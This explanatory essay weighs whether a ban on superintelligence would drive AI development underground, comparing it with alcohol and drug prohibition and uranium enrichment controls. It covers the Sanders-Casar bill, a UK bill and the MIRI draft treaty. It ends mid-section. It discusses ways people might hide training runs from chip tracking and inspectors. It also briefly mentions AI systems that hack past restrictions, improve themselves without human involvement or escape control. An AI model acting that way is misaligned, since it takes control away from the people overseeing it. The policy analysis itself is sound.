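# Alcohol and Drug Prohibition, Uranium Enrichment, and Whether an AI Ban Would Drive Development Underground

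## What an AI ban would forbid and what going underground could mean

The bans on artificial intelligence (AI) that legislators and campaigners proposed in 2025 and 2026 target one kind of AI, superintelligence, which would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have named something like it as their goal. Critics and some of the companies' own staff fear that humans could not control such a system and might not survive it. An open letter published in October 2025 called for a prohibition. Its tens of thousands of signers ranged politically from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama.

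Opponents of an AI ban often argue that it would drive development underground, as bans on alcohol and drugs did. Advocates answer that frontier AI is more like uranium enrichment, which few can do and which requires large facilities that inspectors can find. Judging either comparison requires knowing which acts a ban would make illegal and who might still commit them.

### Making a frontier model

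AI developers need specialised chips because ordinary processors are far too slow. Analysts count a mixed stock of these chips in H100-equivalents, each representing the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A few firms control the supply. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, propose a draft treaty that relies on this limited supply. They reason that governments could police AI because the chips are costly and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them.

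The developer then installs the chips in a data centre, a building with the electricity, cooling and fast connections that thousands of chips need to work on a single computation, called the training run. During the run, the chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, and the software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. These adjustments produce the model's behaviour, which engineers do not write by hand.

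The usual measure of a training run is its compute, counted in operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The total is a product:

$$\text{compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{operations per second per chip} \times \text{seconds}$$

A developer can therefore reach the same total with many chips in a few weeks or with few chips over years, and this trade-off matters a good deal to anyone trying to avoid detection.

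Training produces the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. A large model has hundreds of billions of these numbers, sometimes trillions. Anyone with a copy can run the model, which takes far fewer chips than training it did. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download. Models published this way are called open-weight, and nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

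Research produces better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute, so a training run of fixed size yields a stronger model each year. A limit on compute alone therefore restricts capability less over time, even if everyone obeys it.

### What the proposals would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. Its central clause would permanently forbid building or deploying superintelligence. According to the journalist Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the sponsors define superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition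 is broader than the usual one, since it would cover a system that narrowly beat people at two thirds of cognitive tasks, which few researchers would call superintelligence.

Another clause applies to much less capable systems. Del Schlangen, a critic, quotes it in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and another is skill at breaking into computers by getting round restrictions.

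Schlangen objects that this would outlaw AI already in use, since the sponsors themselves have described current models in those terms. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, warns that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The press release does not have the force of law, though, and a court might well decide that doing part of a researcher's job does not count as automating research. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, takes the milder view that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the wording is still broad, in large part because it includes the word "possess." Read literally, the clause would make it an offense to keep a copy of an open-weight model with a listed trait.

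Casar has said the bill's target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors with no person taking part, Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Schlangen found the term only once in the bill, without a definition.

In addition to the permanent prohibitions, work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations would be suspended immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. The department could order a dangerous model removed from the internet, altered or disabled. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to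 operate and forfeit assets. Recklessness would be enough for a conviction.

When the bill appeared, the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A day earlier, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and not restrain it. Tom's Guide later reported that the bill was still in committee. If it does not pass, it will lapse when this Congress ends in the first days of January 2027. In November, Casar was already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement.

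Britain has its own bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced on 8 September 2026 with support from several parties. According to Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the bill would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to champion an international agreement to ban it everywhere. Miotti is a partisan source, having founded ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill. The group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* also provided for monitoring and restricting the precursors of superintelligence. When Miotti wrote, the bill was before Parliament and more than 70 parliamentarians had called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the measure, but the government had not taken it up.

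Unlike both of these, the MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is a model treaty for governments to negotiate from. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would try to bring in every other state. The treaty would work mainly by counting operations and chips. The parties would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24; smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, 16 such chips would need about two years of continuous running to reach the upper limit, so the chip limit would help enforce the training limit.

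To enforce the limits, intelligence and police agencies would trace existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips as they left the factory. Because algorithms improve, the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or might defeat the monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies but make an exception for this one. No government has taken up their treaty, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

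These proposals apply at different stages of AI development, so an offender would have different things to hide. The treaty applies early, to chips and data centres, so a violator would have to conceal hardware and the electricity it uses. The American pause applies to training runs, with a threshold ten times higher than the treaty's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A new run of either size would be illegal under the treaty, but the American pause would not cover it. The permanent clauses of the American bill depend on what a finished system can do, which nobody knows for certain until someone has trained and tested it. The ban on possession applies to the weights, which fit on a few hard drives. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium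 Act*, would have halted the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safety legislation, but left every existing data centre free to train.

The claim that a ban would drive AI underground could easily be true of one stage but not another. Copying a forbidden file is easy, but training a new frontier model is hard, and training is the stage that advocates of a ban mostly care about.

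### Three ways a ban can fail

The objection predicts displacement, in which a banned activity continues elsewhere, in another form or by other people instead of stopping. Leakage is the share of the activity that continues despite the ban. How much leakage is acceptable depends on the harm. A ban that halves drinking still does some good, but Miotti holds that superintelligence built anywhere threatens every nation. If that is true, a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one violator built it.

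"Underground" can mean a black market, where private groups or individuals illegally produce or trade something. After the United States banned alcohol in 1920, bootleggers distilled spirits, smuggled in more from Canada and sold both to millions of customers. The AI equivalent would be a company or criminal group training a model above the legal limit on hidden or smuggled chips, or people sharing copies of banned model weights.

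Going underground can also mean a secret state programme, in which a government runs or shelters banned development and hides it. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it nuclear weapons, but in the 1980s it pursued uranium enrichment for a bomb. Inspectors learned the extent of the work only after the Gulf War of 1991. An AI version might be a training run in a military data centre belonging to a state that had signed the AI treaty. Scher and colleagues are addressing this case when they write that every party will want assurance that the others have no secret projects.

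The activity may instead move to a country that does not ban it or does not enforce its ban. In 2021 China outlawed Bitcoin mining, the computation that maintains the currency's ledger and earns new coins for whoever performs it. Many operators shipped their machines to Kazakhstan and the United States and continued lawfully. An AI company could likewise move its staff and training runs abroad. Even if no company moved, a national ban could lose much of its effect because rivals elsewhere could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

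People on both sides of the argument tend to slide from one of these to another, and the evidence does not follow them. Bootleggers prospered because a still was cheap and customers were everywhere. That says very little about a government, which can pay for a vast plant, needs no customers and can turn its own police on anyone who talks. Iraq's success in hiding its work is equally poor evidence about a private gang, which has no territory to close to inspectors. The Bitcoin miners who left China were not hiding at all, so their story is about what a ban achieves when the neighbours do not join it. It cannot show whether satellites or power records would have found them had they stayed. (Some did stay and mined covertly, so one ban can produce displacement of more than one form.)

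Controls on uranium enrichment appear to have worked against private groups, while their record with states leaves serious doubts. Governments have enriched uranium in secret more than once, but there are no reports of a private group enriching its own for a bomb.

The remedies differ as well. Police and customs officers deal with black markets, inspectors and intelligence agencies deal with secret state programmes, and governments use diplomacy, sanctions or export controls to deal with permissive jurisdictions. A national law like Sobel's bill can provide directly for policing and customs enforcement, but it has to rely on agreements with foreign governments for the other remedies, so each of the proposals includes an international part.

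Which past ban, if any, predicts what would happen after a ban on superintelligence may well differ for private groups, governments and companies free to relocate.

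## The case that an AI ban would work like alcohol and drug prohibition

People who compare an AI ban with alcohol or drug prohibition mostly predict what private groups would do. They expect that some people would still want the banned systems, that others would build them, and that the authorities would lose track of both. Many other critics never mention alcohol or drugs and predict only that research would go underground or abroad.

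### Who makes the comparison

One of the fullest versions of this argument comes from a participant in an online debate about banning large training runs. The commenter wrote that the AI situation "might be closer to our drug war" than to nuclear non-proliferation, which people treat as a fairly successful prohibition. On this view, governments can easily police the leading companies, much as they regulate big pharmaceutical firms, because those companies have huge stocks of chips and large staffs. It would be far harder to find every small group in the world trying to make an open-weight model improve itself. Such a group could download a frontier model instead of training one, write scaffolding (software that lets the model plan, use tools and check its own work), and have the system improve that scaffolding. The commenter thought that if a ban failed in this way, nobody could predict who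 would win the race or by what method.

Another forum commenter listed bans they considered failures, including those on Olympic doping, luxury goods for North Korea, fissile material, cocaine and heroin. The commenter argued that an AI ban would be even harder to enforce than drug laws, which have worldwide agreement and police forces behind them. Fissile material is an odd example of a failed ban, at least where private groups are concerned.

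After a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause on training the largest AI models, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* also drew a comparison to Prohibition, but only about policing. It predicted that the American government would never mount "prohibition-era-style raids" on companies suspected of illegal training, and it did not discuss bootleggers or stronger products. It expected officials to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, though there would be no easy way to list whom to ask.

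Giulio Prisco, a futurist writer, is often closer to the prohibition argument, though he borrows his slogan from American gun-rights campaigners. In Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), he writes that "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). He expects China to speed up, North Korea or Iran to work in secret, and criminals and terrorists to build "black-market versions" from leaked code or in underground laboratories. This practical argument is not his only reason for opposing a ban, since he calls superintelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and opposes any ban on principle. The argument also covers three very different kinds of violator, and he gives no evidence that the criminals could build such systems.

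Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a more detailed case in 2023, arguing that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Illegal laboratories would keep their staff in their home country and rent chips in countries that had not joined the pause. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps working remotely. Belrose did not base her argument on alcohol or drug prohibition, and most of the mechanisms she described depend on some countries staying out of the pause.

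Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, opposes a ban on superintelligent AI, but the summary of his op-ed that ITIF published does not claim that a ban would drive research underground. The summary, *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025), argues that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security. It adds that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind, which implies that work would continue openly elsewhere. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, a press account of his views, does include the claim that a ban would "drive research underground" or hand it to less trustworthy states, but it attributes the claim to unnamed "proponents" and quotes Castro by name only on other points.

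Some critics in 2026 raised other objections. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Schlangen objected to the bill's wording and penalties. In Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), the columnist Sam Raus urged a focus on regulation and security instead. The full comparison with drugs seems more common in conversation and forum threads than in print, and its supporters rarely explain the steps of the argument.

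### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises: demand for the banned product survives the ban, many small producers can meet that demand cheaply, those producers can hide or move, and what they make is more dangerous than what the law banned.

Demand survives a ban when enough buyers will pay what an illegal seller has to charge. That seller risks prison, confiscation and robbery, and cannot sue a partner who cheats. Economists call the extra charge for these dangers the risk premium. In the simplest model, sellers stay in business as long as

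$$p \ge c + qL$$

where $p$ is the price, $c$ the ordinary cost of making and delivering the product, $q$ the chance that the police catch the seller, and $L$ what the seller then loses. Stricter enforcement raises $q$ or $L$, and the price rises with them. Some buyers give up and the rest pay more. The evidence on drugs, as *Analysis of the UK Government’s 10-Year Drugs Strategy* describes it, fits this fairly well: limiting supply can raise a drug's price, adjusted for purity, and so reduce demand, but arresting dealers and seizing shipments do not seem to reduce supply for long.

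Few consumers would need a banned AI system, since they could keep using the lawful ones. Demand would come instead from people seeking an advantage over their rivals, such as the investors and armed forces that Prisco has in mind. They have a great deal of money, but they would have to spend it up front. A bootlegger could pay for next week's whisky out of this week's sales, but an AI developer has to pay for the whole training run before there is anything to sell. Under the Sanders bill, anyone who funded a prohibited system would also be committing an offence, so the risk premium would apply to the backers too. But a developer who wanted the model for fraud or hacking would need no customers, which would deprive the police of a common way of finding dealers.

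Alcohol was so hard to suppress because many people could make it cheaply. Police could smash a still, and somebody would set up another by the next month. Arrests even help the remaining sellers for a while, because less competition raises prices, but the higher prices then attract newcomers. The commenter who listed the failed bans made the same point, writing that an escalating war on cartels only increases the payoff for new entrants.

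Training a frontier model is nothing like as cheap as running a still at present. Defenders of the analogy therefore rely on falling costs. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. The commenter who drew the drug-war comparison put the doubling time for the efficiency of algorithms at roughly eight months. If both trends continued for four years, hardware would become about 3 times cheaper and algorithms 64 times more efficient, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about half a million dollars:

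$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{2^{48/30} \times 2^{48/8}} \approx \$0.5\text{ million}$$

That is within reach of a moderately successful criminal gang. But the calculation assumes a ban would slow neither trend, and the stricter proposals are designed to slow both.

Some of the ban's strongest supporters accept the underlying worry. In *Why a research ban*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, write that if ordinary consumer hardware became good enough to train powerful AI, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would have to be onerous and would fail sooner. The drug-war commenter, on the other side of the debate, similarly predicted that governments might eventually have to choose between banning computers and letting superintelligence happen. The two sides disagree about whether the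 time gained before then would justify a ban.

Producers must also be able to hide or move. Enforcement catches the careless first, so the producers best at evasion survive and profit most. In the inequality above, if the market price compensates a typical seller for the risk of arrest, a seller with half that risk keeps the difference. Over time the trade passes to people with a talent for concealment, corruption or violence, regardless of how well they make the product.

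Brookings argued that violations of an AI moratorium would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have endless lawful uses. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, an essay by a former adviser to the American government on chip export controls, describes a months-long search for a technical way to pick out only the dangerous uses of AI chips without intruding on everyone else's privacy. The adviser concluded that there was probably none. Both arguments concern telling one use of a chip from another, and neither shows that a private group could conceal several thousand chips. Brookings was also judging a moratorium that relied on self-reporting, which is much weaker than the chip tracking in the MIRI treaty.

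Both sides agree that moving abroad is the easier way to escape a ban that is only national. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* concedes that stopping American companies from building superintelligence anywhere in the world would not be enough, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba openly pursue it. Halting data-centre construction at home would be weaker still, since companies could build abroad or improve their algorithms. ControlAI therefore argues for an international ban, while Prisco opposes any ban.

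The remaining premise is that the activity that survives a ban is more dangerous, partly because a ban changes who does the work. The most law-abiding suppliers leave first because they have reputations and lawful businesses to lose. After 1920, an established brewer had far more to lose than a bootlegger. Something similar could happen among AI researchers. The Los Angeles Times reported that supporters of the Sanders bill included Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. People like them would presumably obey a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some people in the industry already say openly that humanity should give way to AI, and might continue whatever the law said. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to put much less emphasis on safety than lawful ones.

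Secrecy makes this worse, because an illegal laboratory cannot invite outside testers, publish its failures or ask the authorities for help when a system behaves strangely. But secrecy also slows the work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an underground network for sharing results might form, but they expect research to slow a great deal once it is illegal, and even more if people widely understood the danger. A small, reckless laboratory would seldom be as capable as a careful company, though it might be more dangerous if it were.

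### The iron law of prohibition and its AI version

A ban can also make the product more dangerous. In 1986 Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal cannabis, summed this up as "the harder the enforcement, the harder the drugs" and called it the iron law of prohibition. The economist Mark Thornton applied it to alcohol in 1991 in the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*. He argued that as enforcement becomes more intense, the banned substance becomes more potent and varies more in strength from batch to batch, and sellers adulterate it with unknown or dangerous substances.

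The cost of smuggling depends much more on bulk than on strength. Suppose, with invented figures, that a barrel of beer costs $10 and a barrel of whisky, containing ten times as much alcohol, costs $100. Both drinks give the same amount of alcohol per dollar. Now suppose that smuggling either barrel adds $200. The beer then costs $210 and the whisky $300, so alcohol from beer costs seven times as much as alcohol from whisky.

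In general, if the stronger product costs $p_H$, the weaker one costs $p_L$, and evasion adds the same cost $t$ to each, their relative price is

$$\frac{p_H + t}{p_L + t}$$

which falls towards 1 as $t$ rises. Economists call the resulting shift towards the dearer product the Alchian–Allen effect, after Armen Alchian and William Allen. The fall in relative price is certain. The shift in what people buy follows in the simplest model, where buyers choose between two products that can replace each other and their real income stays the same. With many products on the market, it is likely but not guaranteed.

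Drug researchers still use the idea. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* cites British Columbia's shift from heroin to the far stronger fentanyl as a prime example. Buyers can also produce a similar result by switching drugs. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* reports that after Britain banned a range of new synthetic stimulants, users appear to have gone back to cocaine, and toxicologists then found cocaine in many more deaths.

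The drug-war commenter cited Michael Pollan's book *The Botany of Desire*, which attributes the strength of modern cannabis partly to prohibition, since growers had to get a stronger effect from less weight and volume. Illegal AI developers would face similar pressure with chips, which they would have to buy, power and hide, so they would benefit from getting more capability out of each one. The commenter argued that the leading AI companies have so far neglected some software improvements because they could always buy more chips, and that limits on chips would push researchers to find stronger algorithms.

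The claim can be put in numbers. If better algorithms double what an operation can achieve every $d$ months, then a legal limit of $C$ operations will, after $t$ months, allow as much as

$$C \times 2^{t/d}$$

operations would with today's methods. With the commenter's eight months, the MIRI treaty's ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations would after four years allow what now takes about $6.4 \times 10^{25}$. All of that erosion would happen even if a ban had no effect on research. The iron law adds that the ban itself would shorten $d$.

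Lawful developers would also feel this pressure, which has no close parallel in the drug trade. A company that obeyed a limit on the size of its training runs would have a strong reason to get more from each operation. Belrose predicted that legal laboratories would do so by building models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights) and using them more efficiently. The new methods would then spread, since anyone with a computer can use a better algorithm once it is published or leaked, whereas a strong batch of heroin harms the people who take it. The commenter expected a fixed ceiling to hold back the best-equipped companies for a while and bring more groups into the race behind them.

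This is why the MIRI treaty restricts research, and why Yudkowsky and Soares call research into more efficient algorithms "a lethal poison for humanity." They expect a ban that covered such research to lengthen $d$, because researchers would lose their salaries, colleagues and freedom to publish. The iron law is a much bigger problem for a ban on large training runs alone. It is disputed whether a shortage of chips speeds up work on algorithms.

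Two arguments against a ban are in tension. The iron law applies only if enforcement is strict enough to change how people work, while Brookings expected almost no enforcement. If the authorities did nothing beyond collecting certificates, a dishonest company would have little to fear and no special reason to use fewer chips. A critic can hold both views only by predicting enforcement strict enough to make developers adapt but too weak to stop them. American drug policing could be described that way, but enforcement of an AI ban might be laxer or stricter.

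### Which premises the conclusion needs

A critic who only wants to show that a ban would not stop superintelligence has to show that one developer would still want to build it, could afford to, and could either hide or move. That developer could be a government with a secret programme. The critic doesn't have to show that many small groups could build it cheaply, or that the ban would create extra danger. This is why Prisco and Belrose can warn of displacement without mentioning alcohol.

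The argument that an AI ban would work like alcohol prohibition depends on there being many small producers. If only a government or a very large company can build the forbidden system, police have few targets to watch, and closing one makes a difference. The risk premium also matters less when newcomers cannot enter the trade, however high the price goes.

It takes more to show that a ban would be worse than no ban at all, which is what people usually want the comparison to prove. Suppose that leakage is $\ell$ and that each surviving project is $k$ times as dangerous as a lawful one. If the risks are small enough to add together, the total danger rises only when

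$$\ell k > 1$$

With leakage of a tenth, the surviving projects would have to be more than ten times as dangerous on average for a ban to increase total danger. With leakage of two thirds, more than one and a half times as dangerous would be enough. The iron law and the loss of law-abiding suppliers are both arguments that $k$ is large. A critic who says only that a ban would leak has addressed $\ell$ but not $k$.

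People who think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal see little room for $k$ to vary. In the online debate that produced the drug-war comparison, another participant put the chance that a self-improving AI would wipe out humanity at 95 per cent and thought it hardly mattered who built it. On that view, driving development from a careful company to a careless gang adds almost no risk, and even a leaky ban is worth having for the delay. The commenter who feared a drug war thought humanity's chances were better if the most thoughtful developers got there first, so the two could have disagreed about the ban even if they agreed on all the facts about bootlegging.

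## The case that frontier AI is more like uranium enrichment

Advocates of a ban mostly dispute that many small producers could build frontier models illegally. They think building one is far harder than making whisky, and they prefer to compare it to enriching uranium, which governments have tightly controlled since the first atomic bombs.

### How inspectors keep count of uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon designers usually want about 90. Enrichment raises the share by separating uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is little more than 1 per cent heavier, so a plant has to repeat the separation many times. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and needs vast buildings and enormous amounts of electricity. Gas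 centrifuges spin the gas at high speed and need far less space and a small fraction of the power. The largest AI data centres are closer to diffusion plants in size and power use. Centrifuge plants are a weaker comparison for advocates of a ban, because Iran and North Korea hid some of theirs for a time.

Both kinds of plant obey the same arithmetic, because no uranium-235 appears or disappears on the way through:

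$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}$$

Here $F$ is the weight of natural uranium used, $P$ is the weight of enriched uranium produced, and $x_P$, $x_W$ and $x_F$ are the shares of uranium-235 in the enriched uranium, the waste and the natural uranium. If the waste is 0.3 per cent uranium-235, each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 220 kilograms of natural uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, compare what enters a declared plant with what leaves and what remains. A gap may mean that somebody has diverted material.

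Governments could keep similar accounts for AI chips:

$$\text{missing} = \text{made} - \text{scrapped} - \text{located}$$

Chips should be easier to count than uranium, because an inspector can record each one. Uranium residue sticks to the pipes in an enrichment plant, so the plant's records never exactly match the material it holds. But the chip count would have to be nearly complete. If the world had ten million AI chips (an invented figure) and governments lost track of 1 per cent, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a very large training run, provided someone could bring them together and power them unnoticed.

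### Why advocates prefer this precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares call nuclear fission the classic regulated technology in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be. The example is their answer to people who think nobody can stop a technology, and they are not generally in favor of regulation. They think the United States has wrecked its nuclear power industry with onerous rules and that its drug regulator kills more people by delaying medicines than it saves. Their examples show that governments can hold a technology back, sometimes for poor reasons and with great harm.

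Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, makes the comparison more directly. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he likens large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. He would control hardware rather than software, since software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy. Miotti's plan, described in an article for the British broadcaster LBC, depends on the same scarcity, though the article does not mention uranium. A coalition of strong countries would use the West's existing hold over chips and compute to verify a ban, without creating a global regulator.

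Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes the Sanders bill as making superintelligence as legally taboo as enriched uranium. Industry leaders also use nuclear comparisons, but usually to convey danger. Elon Musk, for example, has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The enrichment comparison is about how the technology is made, which matters more for predicting black markets.

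### What would make a ban enforceable

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* gives the fullest account of the premises, though Yudkowsky and Soares call its ideas a first draft that nobody should treat as authoritative. The largest AI data centres house hundreds of thousands of chips, which cost billions of dollars, and training one of the most powerful models occupies such chips for months. Few organisations can pay for that. Few people know how to improve the algorithms, perhaps hundreds or low thousands if one counts the researchers and engineers at top AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a looser count could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Governments could pay the scarce experts to work on something else, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

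The physical inputs are also hard to conceal. Each of these chips uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. It needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a data centre inside a mountain, like the American military's Cheyenne Mountain bunker. They estimate the bunker's diesel generators could power about 10,000 advanced chips, using roughly one tank truck of fuel a day. Running 200,000 chips would take twenty trucks a day.

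These examples apply to the very largest training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares say governments could probably find every relevant data centre so long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. But Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also forbids much smaller runs. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a thousand H100s working at full speed would reach its ceiling of 10^24 operations in about twelve days, using about as much electricity as a large village. So the size of the largest runs is good evidence that nobody could secretly match the leading companies, but much weaker evidence that nobody could secretly break the treaty.

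The advocates' best argument is about equipment. Only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make advanced AI chips, and they need a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machine prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to reproduce the whole supply chain. Centrifuges never had such a bottleneck. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant. Stolen chip designs would be of little use to a country that could not get the machines.

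Aguirre thinks chips are also easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip could check its location and shut down in the wrong place. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit how many could work together. It could also stop after a licensed number of operations until the regulator renewed the licence. He says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious. They write that inspectors would have to visit existing chips in person, and that remote checks could suffice only for new chips designed for verification. If they are right, a ban imposed soon would rely on inspectors for years, as nuclear safeguards do.

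People who use the same analogy can still want very different limits. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a starting cap of 10^27 operations for a model, a thousand times the treaty's ceiling for a training run. It would also cap a model's running speed at 10^20 operations a second, the output of about 100,000 H100s.

The case also assumes that governments have their own reason to stop one another, since scarce machines help only if the countries that control them want to enforce a ban. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues from sovereignty that no state gains if anybody builds an uncontrollable technology that could strip every state of its power. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, expect any government that understood the danger to want a treaty out of fear for its own survival. They think people who predict that some country would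 cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They accept that a few leaders might see the odds that way, and for those cases they want monitoring, coalition pressure and, as a last resort, military force.

Proponents of the comparison cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that governments will use force against enrichment, but also that decades of inspections and sanctions had not ended Iran's program.

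The argument depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence, whether or not they are right. A government that thinks the technology is controllable has a strong motive to build it first, and one that suspects its rivals think so has a motive to prepare. Trump's promise at the United Nations to encourage superintelligence suggests that fear of it is not yet common among the people who would have to act. The campaigners Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence, so countries' interests should align once their leaders understand the risk. But they acknowledge that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and that reluctant countries would need expensive inducements or threats. They put their chance of winning an international ban at about 10 per cent with $50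 million a year and 30 per cent with about $500 million.

### Technologies that states held back

Uranium is one unusually well-documented case of a strategically valuable technology being held back. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, collected many others to counter the belief that this is impossible. Some of these technologies were delayed and others were abandoned. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas finds that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

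That last case supports the uranium analogy most directly, since those states had often decided that a bomb was worth investigating and then stopped. Maas also thinks that any such list is probably too short, because abandoned weapons are less well known than those that were built. Records of them survive only in archives, if at all, and historians may later assume that the weapons would never have worked.

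The motives for restraint in his cases vary. Governments dropped some projects because of danger or treaty commitments, but cost, bureaucratic quarrels and doubts about feasibility ended others. Abandoning a technology because it was too expensive is no evidence that states can refuse a profitable one. One reader disputed his claim that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, and suggested that weak batteries were a more likely cause. Another objected that many of the cases involve only one or two countries, so they do not show that restraint slowed development worldwide.

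Maas concludes that the technologies states gave up tended to take a long time to develop with no profitable product along the way, to belong to a single institution, or to disgust the public. AI has these features weakly or not at all. Companies, for example, sell each model while they work on the next. Maas argues that policymakers should study restraint as a fallback, but does not claim it would be easy or wise.

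### Cocaine, Xanax and chip factories

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, offers a version of this argument that accepts much of what critics say about drug prohibition. His essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Plan A is a managed slowdown that would let AI advance under a rising ceiling. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it is meant to stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

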